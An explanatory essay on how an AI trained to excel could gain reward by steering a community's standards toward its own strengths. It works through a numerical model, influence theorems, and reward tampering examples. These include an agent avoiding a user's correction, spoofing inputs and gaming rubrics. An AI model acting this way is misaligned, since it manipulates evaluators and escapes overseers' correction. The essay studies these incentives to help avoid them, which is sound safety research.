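# Incentives for an excellence-seeking AI to redefine excellence toward its own strengths

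## Standards of excellence and an agent trained to excel

An AI system trained to do excellent work can raise its score either by doing better work or by changing what people count as good. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people actually want, have reason to care about the difference wherever people revise the standards they use to judge work, as they do in fiction, mathematics and most of the arts and sciences.

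Suppose a developer trains an AI novelist on readers' ratings, and its books are strong on atmosphere but weak on plot. The system can raise its ratings by learning to write better plots. It can also raise them by writing the same kind of book, adding prefaces that treat plot as a crude pleasure, and publishing so much that readers come to judge novels mainly by atmosphere. If only the readers' taste has changed, the later books are no better by the readers' original standards.

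A *standard of excellence* is the set of criteria a community uses to judge work at a given time, along with the weight it gives each one. The *evaluative community* is whoever sets and applies the standard. For fiction, this means readers, reviewers, editors and, increasingly, other AI models. *Canon steering* means changing the community's standard so that one's own kind of work scores higher. The AI novelist can do this without lying or breaking any rule, and much of what it does will look ordinary, since human novelists also argue for their own kind of book.

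### Practices and their moving standards

In *The Nature of the Virtues*, an excerpt from *After Virtue*, the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre (1981) defined a *practice* as a complex, cooperative and socially established activity in which people achieve certain goods by trying to meet the activity's own standards of excellence. In doing so, they extend both their abilities and their idea of what the activity is for. Chess, farming, physics and painting are practices in this sense, but tic-tac-toe and planting turnips are not.

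MacIntyre explains *internal goods* with the example of a seven-year-old who wants candy but has no interest in chess. An adult gives the child fifty cents' worth of candy for playing once a week and another fifty cents' worth for winning. As long as candy is the only reason to play, the child has every reason to cheat if cheating will work. In time the child may come to value things that only chess or a very similar game can offer, such as a particular kind of analytical skill. These are internal goods, and a child who plays for them loses them by cheating. People can get external goods, such as candy, money and prestige, in other ways, and one person's gain typically leaves less for others. Achieving an internal good benefits everyone in the practice, as when Turner transformed the painting of the sea.

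An AI trained on ratings starts in roughly the same position as the child who plays chess for candy. One important difference is that the AI novelist changes the rules for judging novels, so its books then really do score well under the new rules. A child who cheats at chess leaves the rules as they were, so anyone who notices can call it cheating.

Objecting that the rules have changed is not enough either. MacIntyre argues that newcomers to a practice have to accept the authority of its best standards so far, or they will never learn, for example, to hear what is good in a late Bartók quartet. But he also holds that those standards remain open to criticism, and that the history of a practice such as painting or physics changes its goals.

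A successful work can help turn what was considered a fault into a virtue. The electric guitar is a clear example, which Kazakov (2021) describes in *Exclusion and Legitimacy*, a thesis on MacIntyre's concept of practices. In the 1950s, guitarists generally valued a clean tone, and distortion was mostly an accident of overdriven or faulty equipment. In 1965, the Rolling Stones had a hit with "(I Can't Get No) Satisfaction", whose main riff was played through a fuzz pedal. Demand for distortion pedals surged, and later genres such as heavy metal developed their own exacting standards for good distortion.

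### "Promote x x-ingly"

The writer Peli Grietzer applied MacIntyre's account to AI in a 2023 post, *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs*, and at greater length in a 2026 essay in The Gradient, *After Orthogonality*. As an alternative to plain maximizing, Grietzer proposes that an AI's values should have the form "promote x x-ingly", such as promoting mathematics mathematically or kindness kindly. An AI trying to maximize honesty over its lifetime might deceive its developers today to stop them from making it less honest tomorrow, while an AI that promotes honesty honestly would refuse to deceive them.

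Both texts give the same rough definition. Every action gets a rating for how much of the quality x it has. The agent then values a possible action *a* by adding two terms, which one can write as

U(a) = f(x(a)) + g(expected total x of the agent's future actions, given a)

Here *f* is a bounded function of the act's own excellence, and *g* is a more tightly bounded function of the agent's future excellence. Suppose *f* runs from 0 to 10 and *g* from 0 to 3. A proof worth 8 today that opens up a new field, earning the full 3 for the future, beats a proof worth 9 today that earns only 1. A fraudulent proof worth 2 today loses to both, however much good mathematics its proceeds would fund, because the future can never contribute more than 3. The agent will therefore sacrifice a little present excellence for later excellence, but not a lot.

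Grietzer expects this to work only for self-promoting qualities, meaning that acting with more of the quality now typically leads to more of it later. Grietzer's model is the mathematician Terence Tao's description of good mathematics, which tends to lead to more good mathematics, often of quite different kinds. An actor's career can work the same way. Someone who acts well in a regional theater gets invited to work with better directors and learns to act better still, without first needing political power to get the directors' attention. Grietzer grants that the fit between excellence and usefulness is only approximate. If a billionaire promised $100 billion to mathematics on condition that a famous mathematician do some long division by hand, the long division would be the most useful piece of mathematics to do but not the most excellent.

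Grietzer bases a safety argument on this, claiming that an AI trained to promote mathematics mathematically "will only care about influencing the future by feeding excellent mathematical work" into the practice. Grietzer is less sure what counts as doing mathematics. Opening a programming console presumably does, and harvesting the Earth for computing power must not if the AI is to be safe, but the boundary is hard to state. Grietzer thinks the prospects of finding a natural one are good, "but not simple".

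### What the permitted channel can carry

Even if the boundary holds and the AI mathematician only ever publishes mathematics, it could still shift the field's standards, because published work is one of the main ways they change. Tao, in a passage that Grietzer quotes, writes that what counts as good mathematics in a field should depend on the state of the field, and that mathematicians should keep debating and updating it. He adds that a consensus can unbalance a field if nobody detects and corrects the problem. An AI that is superb at long computational proofs and poor at short explanatory ones could publish a run of first-rate long proofs and leave mathematicians caring less about explanation. So publishing mathematics, which Grietzer leaves open to the agent, is also a means of canon steering.

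The formula does not close this gap, because rating an action requires a standard and neither text specifies whose standard rates the agent's future actions. If the agent uses the community's current standard, changing that standard does not raise the future term. But if it uses the standard the community will hold at the time, it can raise the future term by changing the standard, without getting any better at mathematics.

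In an illustrative version of the novelist's case, two manuscripts are each worth 9 by the taste of today's readers. One would leave that taste alone and earn 1 for the future, while the other would make atmosphere fashionable and earn 2. An agent that uses the standard of the day picks the second manuscript. The tight bound on *g* works against fraud because it matters when an agent has to give up present excellence to gain future excellence. Here the agent gives up nothing, so the bound offers little protection against steering taste through excellent work.

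Grietzer mentions in a note to both texts that a richer version could add a third term for the future excellence of everyone else. This would help in some cases. If taste shifts toward the AI's strengths and away from those of human novelists, the novelists' ratings fall and the third term counts against the shift. But if the novelists respond by imitating the AI, their ratings recover, and the third term may favor the shift.

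The self-promotion test has a similar weakness. Books that make readers like their style more will get high ratings now and higher ratings later, so a test based on the ratings of the day will count that style as self-promoting. Grietzer comes close to this point in conceding that some forms of "anti-excellence" also promote themselves.

### Grietzer's reply, and the dominant producer

Grietzer's answer, which is a good one for ordinary practices, begins by comparing two scientific communities. In one, scientists spread what they believe to be true mainly by submitting research. In the other, they also use propaganda, bribery and fraud. Only in the first community does science itself determine which contributions survive, rather than somebody's theory of where science ought to go. Grietzer likens this process to natural selection among attempts at excellence.

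Grietzer further argues that a practice's ultimate norms are partly defined by the succession of norms that emerges as people make their best attempts at excellent work. In a note to the essay, Grietzer calls it mainly "true by causation" that excellent work is the best thing to shape a practice's *activities*, and mainly "true by definition" that it is the best thing to shape the practice's *value judgments*. On this view, if readers come to prize atmosphere because the AI's books are so good at it, that is simply how fiction has developed, and no standard outside the history of fiction shows the new taste to be a mistake. Similarly, few people would call heavy metal a corruption of guitar playing merely because a hit record changed listeners' tastes.

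This is persuasive as long as many people contribute to the practice and its judges have formed their taste on many kinds of work. A bad new fashion then has to compete with other styles and win over readers who remember other books. When one producer supplies most of the work, readers have much less to choose from, and they have learned to read largely from that producer. But the definition still applies, because the norms have still succeeded one another through attempts at excellence. The result therefore counts as excellence, and the definition alone gives nobody grounds to say that something went wrong.

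Grietzer would probably not accept that result. In another note, Grietzer says that the selection process should keep a rich and continually updated relationship to the best-informed ideals of individual practitioners. The note does not explain how those ideals can stay well informed when nearly everything the practitioners read has one source. Grietzer might also say that an AI that chooses between two equally good manuscripts by their effect on taste is no longer making a best effort at excellence. That may be right, but readers see only the manuscript, and the definition does not supply the criteria needed to tell legitimate development from self-serving development.

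Grietzer also concedes in the essay that the argument may not deter a "god-like optimizer" able to simulate whole civilizations, but holds that any lesser agent can best pursue its vision of a practice by attempting excellent work. A dominant producer needs far less foresight than such an optimizer, because it only has to predict how readers will respond to its own books, and it sees the results at scale.

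AI already accounts for a large share of publishing, but no single system dominates it yet. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) estimates that the spread of language models tripled the number of new books between 2022 and 2025, and that books containing AI text made up more than half of the 2025 releases. Many authors wrote those books, using several different models. But counting author names would overstate the variety. The Decoder's *Human writers face an impossible race against chatbots* describes one romance author, Coral Hart, who produced more than 200 novels in a year with AI models and publishes under 21 pen names.

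The volume of AI writing has not so far shifted readers' taste toward it. Reimers and Waldfogel find that books containing AI text have lower quality, as measured by how much people use them. Some readers now treat the habits of AI prose as faults. The Week's *When bots write books* recounts how Hachette canceled the US release of the horror novel *Shy Girl* on suspicion that AI had written much of it; its author blames an acquaintance who edited the book. Readers of the British edition had counted "sharp" or "sharply" 159 times in 247 pages. But a publisher of AI romance novels quoted by The Decoder says that such books sell fine if the author hides the use of AI. Readers may be objecting to the label as much as the prose, and a style that nobody recognizes as AI could still shape what they expect from a novel.

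### Side effects and rewarded change

Whether an AI would learn to steer a canon depends on how its developer trains it. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores what a system does and adjusts the system to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The score is called the *reward*, and the rule the system learns for choosing its actions is called its *policy*.

In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write stories. The model wrote five stories for each prompt, and a *judge model*, which scores another model's work, marked each one against a written rubric. The judge gave up to 100 points for six qualities, such as narrative arc and depth of character, and took off up to 151 for ten faults, such as predictability and generic language. It could also give a bonus and a penalty, of up to 8 points each, for anything the rubric had missed. After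 the scores were adjusted for repetition and length, training made the stories that beat their group's average more likely and the others less likely. The rubric is a small standard of excellence whose criteria and weights anyone can read.

A judge model is an imperfect substitute for a community of readers. The story-scoring model in *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) agreed with human judgments of creativity 68% of the time. The judge can also come from the same model family as the writer, so both may drift in the same direction. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tested this by comparing models at successive stages of training. Training made the models' writing more predictable but barely increased their preference for predictable writing as judges. That is evidence against a simple joint drift, but every trained judge failed a basic competence check when asked which story was more *creative*.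 In an appendix, Grietzer suggests building the next scoring model from the trained agent, which would link judge and writer even more closely.

The last term, *horizon*, is the number of future steps of reward that count when training reinforces an action or an agent chooses one. In POLARIS the horizon is a single story. Each story earns its own score, and any effect it might have on the scores of later stories does not count.

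The standard in POLARIS still changed. Rajendhran and colleagues noticed that models trained toward the rubric's positive qualities wrote purple prose, so they added a penalty for overwrought language. The models' output prompted this change, but the change penalized the models' own habits, and no reward had encouraged them to bring it about. The fuzz riff in "Satisfaction" was a more welcome side effect. Kazakov notes that Keith Richards had recorded it as a placeholder for a horn part and panicked when he first heard it on the radio.

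The developer of the AI novelist could also train it over a longer horizon of several years, crediting each book with the ratings of later books. A book that nudges readers toward preferring atmosphere would then get credit for part of the higher ratings that follow, and training would make such books more likely. This can happen even if nothing in the system represents readers' taste or a plan to change it.

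One can tell the two situations apart by comparing two books that were equally good by readers' standards when they came out, only one of which later shifted taste toward its author's strengths. If training reinforces that book more strongly because of the shift, it rewards canon steering. If it reinforces both equally, the shift is a side effect. A side effect can still do a great deal of damage, since many similar books might narrow readers' taste even if training doesn't reward this, and removing the reward for steering would not be enough for a developer to prevent it.

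## When moving the standard pays: a worked model

An agent has an incentive to move a community's standard only if it can change the standard and that change can affect its reward. The AI novelist meets both conditions because its books shape what readers like, and what readers like determines its ratings. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses the same two conditions to define an *instrumental goal*, which is an event that the agent can cause and that raises the reward it observes.

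For moving the standard to pay, the agent must be able to affect it. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, asked only whether an agent would do better if it could control a given variable. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) objects that this test includes events the agent cannot feasibly bring about. An AI novelist that is strong on atmosphere would benefit if its readers' schoolteachers had taught them to look down on plot. But it cannot change their schooling, so the benefit gives it no reason to act differently.

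### The path from book to taste to rating

A *causal influence diagram* is a drawing of a decision problem. Its nodes stand for the agent's decisions, the reward it tries to maximize and whatever else matters, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first may directly affect the second. For the AI novelist, the important part of the diagram is this path:

this year's book → readers' standard next year → next year's rating

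Another path runs from each book straight to its own rating, and the developer wants the agent to earn its reward that way.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves that a diagram with one decision allows an incentive to control a variable exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through that variable, to the reward. Choosing a whole policy can count as the one decision, so the result also covers an agent that writes many books.

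Without such a path, the agent cannot gain by moving the standard, whatever the numbers are. A developer who counted only this year's rating would remove the path above, but a preface that swayed readers while they were rating the same book would create a new one.

But the path alone does not prove an incentive exists, because an arrow only means that one thing *may* depend on another. Readers might ignore the prefaces. The novelist might be exactly as good at plot as at atmosphere, so its ratings stay the same however readers weigh the two. Or its ratings might already be as high as the scale allows, which is close to an exception Everitt, Hutter and colleagues mention for tampering with a reward function.

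Exact independence of this kind is rare. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues cite a proof that nearly all probability distributions make two variables dependent if the graph permits it, and they expect something similar to hold for incentives. A path in the graph is therefore a good reason to look more closely, but we need numbers to tell how strong the incentive is and whether it outweighs the disadvantages of acting on it.

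### Depth and polish

Suppose that readers score books on just two qualities, depth and polish, and that *w* is the weight they put on polish:

score = (1 − w) · depth + w · polish

In this invented example, the AI's books score 4 for depth and 9 for polish, and a human rival's books score 8 for depth and 4 for polish. These numbers let us work out exactly when the AI gains by moving the standard.

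Readers start with w = 0.3, so the AI scores 5.5 and the rival 6.8. If w were 0.8, the AI would score 8.0 and the rival 4.8. The AI overtakes the rival once w passes 4/9, or about 0.44.

The AI can use one book for steering. This book, a thin volume arguing that polish is what really matters in fiction, scores only 1.5 but raises w to 0.8 for every later book. Otherwise w stays at 0.3. The developer uses a *live standard*, scoring each book by the standard readers hold when it comes out. The totals are as follows.

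| Books counted | Ordinary books only | Steering with the first book |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 11 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 16.5 | 17.5 |
| 4 | 22 | 25.5 |
| 10 | 55 | 73.5 |

Steering lowers the AI's score by 4 points once and raises it by 2.5 points on each later book, for a net loss over two books and a net gain over three. The AI's later books are still worth 5.5 by the readers' original standard. The rival writes as well as before but now scores 2 points lower.

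Developers often discount later rewards instead of cutting them off at a fixed horizon. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the next book's score counts γ times as much as this one's, the score after that γ² times as much, and so on. Over an endless series, ordinary books are worth 5.5/(1 − γ) and steering is worth 1.5 + 8γ/(1 − γ). Steering is better when

1.5(1 − γ) + 8γ > 5.5

which means that γ must exceed 4/6.5, or about 0.615. At γ = 0.9 the totals are 55 and 73.5, the same as for ten undiscounted books.

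### Dynamic rewards

The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a single reward function that never changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend this to a *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process*, or DR-MDP, which has five parts:

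- a set of states S
- a set Θ of ways in which the evaluator might judge
- a set of actions A
- a transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the chance that action *a* leads to a new state s′ and a new way of judging θ′
- a reward function R_θ for each θ in Θ

In the depth-and-polish example, Θ contains the two weights, 0.3 and 0.8, and the agent's actions are to write an ordinary book or a steering one.

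Because the same action can now earn different rewards under different θ, somebody has to decide which θ does the scoring. One choice is *real-time reward*, which scores each step by the θ that the evaluator holds at that step. Over a horizon of H steps, the agent maximizes the expected value of

R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … up to step H − 1

This formalizes the live standard. An alternative is to score every step by the starting standard, θ₀, but that has its own problems.

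Carroll and colleagues measure influence against *inaction*, a policy under which the AI system always does nothing. An objective creates an *incentive for reward influence* if every optimal policy makes the evaluator's θ evolve differently than it would under inaction. In the example, real-time reward creates no such incentive over two books, but it does over three, where the best plan is to use the first book to steer the evaluator.

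The word "every" in the definition matters when two policies tie. If steering moved w only to 0.5, the agent would earn 27.5 over five books whether it steered or not. Leaving readers alone would then be one of its optimal policies, so it would have no incentive to influence them.

This test differs from the one in *Agent Incentives*, where an instrumental control incentive depends on what would happen if the agent's choice affected the standard and nothing else. Over two books, the AI could then keep writing ordinary books while the standard moved as if the AI had steered it. It would score 5.5 and then 8.0, for a total of 13.5 instead of 11. The AI therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the standard, even though actually steering it would lower the total. The paper's test leaves out the weak book the AI must write to move the standard.

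The other difference is in how side effects are treated. Carroll and colleagues describe an objective that rewards an agent only for acting as randomly as possible. If random behavior happens to change people's preferences, they count this as an incentive for influence. The path test does not, because the agent gains nothing from the change. Their wider definition is useful for finding out whether a system will change a community's taste at all, but finding out whether training rewards canon steering in particular requires the path test as well as the sums.

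Inaction can also be a hard baseline to define, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. Taste in fiction changes even without AI. If readers were going to move to w = 0.8 by the third book anyway, steering would gain the AI 2.5 points on the second book and nothing afterward, which is less than the 4 points it gives up to steer them.

The model was built for one person's changing preferences, though its creators think it would adapt easily to a group's. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) studies how the effects of alignment across a whole population depend on who is connected to whom and how much people differ. If the developer averages readers' scores, a single w can represent readers with different weights, because the average score depends only on the average weight. If the steering book persuaded half the readers and left the rest at 0.3, the average weight would be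 0.55. The AI would gain 1.25 points per book, and steering would be worthwhile from five books on. A single w does not capture how readers persuade one another, which could spread the new taste or stop it.

### What a long horizon guarantees

Carroll and colleagues prove a general result, their Theorem 1, about what happens under real-time reward as the horizon grows. It assumes:

- a finite DR-MDP with exactly two reward functions, an original and an influenced one
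- deterministic transitions, so that each action has one certain result
- a reachable state in which the agent can take an "influence action", which is the only way to bring about the influenced reward function
- no way back to the original reward function afterward

Suppose the average reward the agent could earn after influencing the evaluator exceeds its best long-run average without influence by more than some positive margin. Then for any sufficiently long horizon, every optimal policy influences the evaluator.

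The proof constructs a policy that reaches the influence action as quickly as possible, takes it, and then acts well under the new reward function. The reward lost in getting there is finite, so its effect on the average reward shrinks to zero as the horizon grows. Each policy that avoids influence therefore earns a lower average reward than the constructed policy once the horizon is long enough. Because only finitely many such policies need to be considered, a single horizon exists beyond which this is true of all of them.

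The depth-and-polish example meets these conditions. It has two standards, the steering book always works, and readers never change back. The long-run averages are 8.0 with steering and 5.5 without it. By the theorem, steering must do better than not steering over some long enough horizon, and the table shows that three books are enough.

Real communities do not fit these assumptions exactly, but the incentive can survive without them. Suppose the effect of each steering book lasts for two books before readers return to w = 0.3. An AI that then steers again each time will average (1.5 + 8 + 8)/3, or about 5.8, which is still more than the 5.5 it would average without steering. If the effect lasts for only one book, the average drops to 4.75 and steering is no longer worthwhile. If the steering book had only a 50% chance of working, the expected gain would be 1.25 points per later book, and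 a single attempt would be worthwhile over a run of five or more books.

However, a longer horizon does not always favor influence. In one of the paper's toy examples, leaving the person alone earns 1 point per step. Influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9 points, and one point less each step after that. Influence is the better plan only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A literary fashion that readers gradually tired of could behave like this. The theorem does not apply because the rewards of influence do not last.

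### What drives the result

The score can also be written as depth + w · (polish − depth). Moving w therefore changes the agent's score by

gain per book = change in w × (polish − depth)

Steering gives the agent more total reward over H books if (H − 1) times this gain is larger than the one-time loss. If reward continues forever and is discounted by γ per book, steering gives more if γ is larger than loss/(loss + gain). Each row of the table below changes one thing about the original example. The less lopsided agents also start with a score of 5.5, so their one-time loss from steering is still 4.

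| Version | Cost | Gain per book | Pays from | Pays if γ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4 | 2.5 | 3 books | 0.615 |
| Steering book scores 4.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 2 books | 0.286 |
| Steering book scores 0 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 4 books | 0.688 |
| w moves only to 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 6 books | 0.8 |
| w moves only to 0.4 | 4 | 0.5 | 10 books | 0.889 |
| Depth 4.9, polish 6.9 | 4 | 1 | 6 books | 0.8 |
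| Depth 5.2, polish 6.2 | 4 | 0.5 | 10 books | 0.889 |
| Depth 5.5, polish 5.5 | 4 | 0 | never | never |

The quality lost by writing the steering book matters a great deal over short horizons. If that book were as good as any other, steering would be worthwhile as soon as one later book counted. The AI novelist's choice between two equally good manuscripts is an example.

An agent that is equally good at everything gains nothing from reweighting, whether it scores 5.5 on both qualities or 9 on both. The same holds for any number of criteria whose weights add up to 1, because raising one weight lowers the others by the same total. The incentive comes from uneven scores, which very capable agents can have too. An AI that scores 7 on depth and 10 on polish would gain 1.5 points per book from the same shift.

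There are two limits to this. Even a balanced agent would benefit if readers became more lenient and scored every book higher, but so would its rivals. And an agent that is balanced on the criteria readers use now may be lopsided on one they have not thought of yet. If it alone can write a 5,000-page saga without an inconsistency, it would gain if readers started to care about consistency at that length.

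The human rival has the opposite incentive. Moving w from 0.3 to 0 would earn the rival an extra 1.2 points per book, and undoing the AI's shift would earn back 2. A community whose authors are lopsided in different ways may therefore have some protection, because they pull the standard in different directions.

The AI could also learn to write deeper books. Suppose it can use one book for this, again losing 4 points, and raise its depth from 4 to 8. At w = 0.3 this adds 2.8 points to each later book, slightly more than steering does. The AI could also do both. With a depth of 8 and a polish of 9, it would score 8.3 under the old standard and 8.8 under the new one, so it would have less incentive to steer, but steering would still raise its total score over a long enough horizon.

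Steering also makes improvement less attractive. Once w is 0.8, the same increase in depth adds only 0.8 points per book, and the AI needs six later books instead of two to come out ahead. An agent that steers first may have little reason to fix the weakness that made steering attractive.

### From incentive to behavior

The analysis so far concerns the best policy, which a trained agent will not necessarily follow. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) separates three questions about incentives that are easily confused. An incentive for a behavior is *present* to the extent that the behavior would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training experience, the learner would come to show the behavior more often than chance. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

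Their example is a recommender system scored on how well it predicts clicks. If some users are easier to predict than others, the system has an incentive to drive the less predictable ones away. A learning algorithm that does not account for how its recommendations change its audience may never find this strategy. Even an algorithm that does may not use it, because working out which recommendations would make people leave may be too hard, or because other ways of improving the score may work better.

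In the depth-and-polish example, the AI has an incentive to move the standard once three books count. Training reveals that incentive only if the steering book gets credit for the scores of the books that follow. The AI also has to happen to write a steering book during training, and the benefit has to be noticeable. Over three books the advantage is one point out of about 17, which ordinary variation in readers' scores could easily hide. Over ten books it is 18.5 points, which would be much harder to miss.

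An AI may therefore have an incentive to steer even if it has never done so. Krueger and colleagues point out that a learner can fail to pursue a revealed incentive because of limited capacity, too little training or bad luck, so it is difficult to tell from behavior alone which incentives are revealed. A more capable model trained in the same way, with the same reward, might start steering.

Removing the incentive would still leave side effects. But Krueger and colleagues think removing it is often better than rewarding a system for keeping people's preferences as they are, because people should remain free to change their minds when they meet a good argument.

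## The comparison with reward tampering

The steering book in the depth-and-polish example raises the AI's later scores by changing how readers score. This is closely related to *reward tampering*, in which an agent inappropriately influences the process that produces its reward. Everitt and colleagues describe reward tampering in the paper cited earlier for its definition of an instrumental goal.

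### Intended and implemented reward

A designer has some task in mind, and the *intended* reward function is the one that would encourage it. The *implemented* reward function is the one the agent actually faces, typically a computer program that turns information about the world into a number. That number is the *observed* reward. At step t, with the world in state S_t, the two rewards are

intended reward = R(S_t; Θ*)

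observed reward = R(S_t; Θ_t)

Here Θ* is the intended way of scoring and Θ_t is the one used at step t. Θ* stays fixed, but users may correct Θ_t over time, and the agent may be able to change it too.

The most direct way to tamper is to change the reward function itself. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves in sequence, and a capable agent could perhaps use it to give itself the maximum score.

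An agent can also leave the reward function working as designed but feed it false information, which Everitt and colleagues call tampering with its *inputs*. They imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses the bug to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

Designers often train a reward function on people's feedback, and interfering with that feedback is called *feedback tampering*. An agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer might write its own update that gives it the maximum reward whatever it does. Everitt and colleagues class feedback tampering as a kind of tampering with the reward function, because the function changes whether the agent alters it directly or through the feedback.

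According to Everitt and colleagues, an agent tampers if it influences the implemented reward function by breaking one of the conditions under which the user expects that function to eventually match the intended one. These conditions usually include that the agent leaves the source code and the feedback alone. Other influence is not tampering. For example, a user who sees an agent make a mistake may change the reward function because of it, which is how correction should work.

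### Rocks and diamonds

The main example is a gridworld, a small board of squares where an agent moves and pushes objects. The intended task is to bring diamonds to a goal area. At every step, the agent should gain 1 point for each diamond in that area and lose 1 point for each rock there.

Two special squares on the board set the scoring rule, one for the value of a rock and the other for the value of a diamond. Each value flips between +1 and −1 when the agent stands on its square. The rule starts out wrong, with rocks worth +1 and diamonds −1. A user also stands on the board. If the agent visits the user without walking around them or stepping on the special squares, both values change to the intended ones.

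With just one rock and one diamond, the observed reward per step is as follows.

| In the goal area | Starting rule | User's correction | Both values at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock only | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Diamond only | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The agent can observe at most 1 point per step under the starting rule, by bringing in the rock, and at most 1 under the corrected rule, by bringing in the diamond. But if it avoids the user and steps on the diamond square, it can bring in both objects and observe 2 points per step, even though that result is worth 0 under the intended rule.

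Everitt and colleagues conclude that an optimal standard agent, meaning one that maximizes its total observed reward, will set both values to +1 and collect rocks and diamonds. It doesn't need to dislike diamonds or the user to do this, because the special squares affect its reward just as the rocks do.

An agent that avoids the user is tampering, even if it never touches the special squares, because it prevents a correction. The counterpart in a practice is *lock-in*, or holding evaluators to an old standard they would otherwise revise. An AI novelist whose readers already care mostly about atmosphere would gain by keeping them from developing a taste for plot.

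Everitt and colleagues also point out that the rules of movement alone do not determine what counts as tampering. Stepping on a special square is an ordinary move unless somebody specifies that these squares represent the reward function and that the agent should leave them alone. Similarly, a preface that criticizes plot is ordinary literary criticism until somebody specifies how readers' standards are supposed to change.

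### From the board to a practice

In a practice, the community's standard takes the place of the implemented reward function, and the community's judgments are the feedback. For the readers who care only about depth and polish, Θ_t is *w*, the weight they put on polish. A review or a prize scores one book and also shows later readers, editors and juries what good work looks like, which helps form the standard they will use.

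An agent can influence those judgments in several ordinary ways. Publishing changes which books readers have in mind when they judge the next one. Teaching shapes future evaluators, and reviewing affects which of its rivals' books get noticed. The agent can also argue about the weights directly in criticism, as the AI novelist does in its prefaces.

Canon steering comes closest to feedback tampering. The agent influences the judgments from which the standard develops, but readers update the standard themselves. The causal path is the same as in the gridworld, where an action changes the scoring rule and the changed rule affects later rewards.

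The other kinds of tampering also have counterparts in fiction. If the AI broke into a bookseller's website and changed three-star ratings to five stars, it would be tampering with the scoring. If it published a novel as the lost work of a famous author, it would be tampering with the inputs, because readers would judge the book by their usual standard but with false information about it. Like cheating at chess, both leave the standard unchanged, so readers who find out can correct the score.

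### The missing intended standard

The gridworld has an intended rule that the agent cannot change, so a score of 2 points for a rock and a diamond is false. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a simulation platform for studying tampering, is set up the same way. It stores rewards in physical objects, for instance as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push around. The simulator also keeps a true reward that the agent cannot affect, so researchers can compare the two.

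Kumar and colleagues apply the idea to a personal assistant whose user rates it. An assistant that gets its user hooked on games might make that user's preferences easier to predict and satisfy, and so earn higher ratings. Kumar and colleagues count this as tampering because they define the true reward by the user's "idealized preferences prior to any manipulation".

A practice may have no such standard. Readers acquired their taste from books, teachers and critics, so it was never free of influence. Setting aside only the manipulative influences would require already knowing which those were, and the true reward was supposed to help decide that.

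The choice of intended standard changes how we judge the history of the electric guitar. If the standard is the clean tone of the 1950s, the later taste for distortion is a series of errors. If the standard is instead what guitarists of that time would have valued after hearing the best music made with distortion, the later music influences the standard we use to judge it.

In the depth-and-polish example, the 2.5 points that the AI gains per book are the difference between its scores under the old and new standards. We can't tell from that difference which standard is right. Everitt and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a single, fixed intended task.

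A developer could choose the missing standard. If the developer defines the task as writing novels that readers of 2026 would value, an AI that steers later readers toward polish could score well without doing the task. The comparison with tampering is then exact, but only relative to the developer's instructions, and readers and writers don't have to accept a company's choice of year.

In some practices, part of the standard doesn't depend on what the community thinks. Mathematicians' preferences don't affect whether a proof follows from its axioms, so an AI that got a journal to accept false proofs by hiding their gaps would be tampering in the ordinary sense. But mathematicians also have to work out which theorems are interesting and how much a good explanation should count, and an AI can influence those judgments without making any mathematical mistakes.

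Conditions may be more useful to a practice than an intended function. A community might agree that critics should disclose who pays them, and that no author should secretly review a rival, without agreeing on what its taste should become. It could then object when an agent breaks these conditions. But in the original account, the conditions matter because they are supposed to lead to the intended reward function. A practice without an intended standard needs some other reason for having them.

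### Persuasion and endorsement

A square on the board flips whenever the agent stands on it, whereas a preface may not convince readers, and other critics can answer it. Readers may also have good reason to be convinced, for example if they had been giving plot too much weight.

The theory of reward tampering still covers some influence on people. Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms affect users' emotions to get more likes. They say that if this is true, and the intended task is to serve useful content, the algorithms already tamper with their reward process. A critic's argument is different because it can give readers a reason to revise their view of fiction, while making users angry gives them no reason to revise their view of what is useful.

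The evaluators may also endorse the result. The gridworld's user, who wants diamonds, would presumably object to finding rocks in the goal area, but readers who have come to care mostly about polish will like the AI's books and may be glad their taste changed. Kumar and colleagues warn that a system can influence people until they give positive feedback to actions they would not have endorsed at first. Such approval is weak evidence of improvement, because successful steering would produce it whether the new taste was better or worse. Yet ignoring it completely would mean ignoring what listeners learned about distortion by hearing it used well.

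Persuasion is also harder to detect than tampering. A developer can compare an altered scoring program with the original, but a campaign to shift people's idea of excellence consists of books, lessons and reviews, each of which could be honest and good by itself.

### Gaming a standard that stays put

Reward tampering excludes what Everitt and colleagues call *gaming*, where the agent exploits a mistake in the reward function without changing the function or the way information reaches it. Suppose readers tend to overrate novels with twist endings. An AI that puts a twist in every book is gaming their standard, provided they weigh a novel's qualities the same way before and after. The purple prose in POLARIS was also gaming, because the models were responding to a rubric they did not alter.

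A community can often deal with gaming by revising its standard, as the POLARIS researchers did. Revision is much less reliable against canon steering, because the agent influences the revision itself. An AI might also combine the two, first gaming readers' weakness for twists and then publishing hundreds of books with twists, which leads readers to see a twist as essential.

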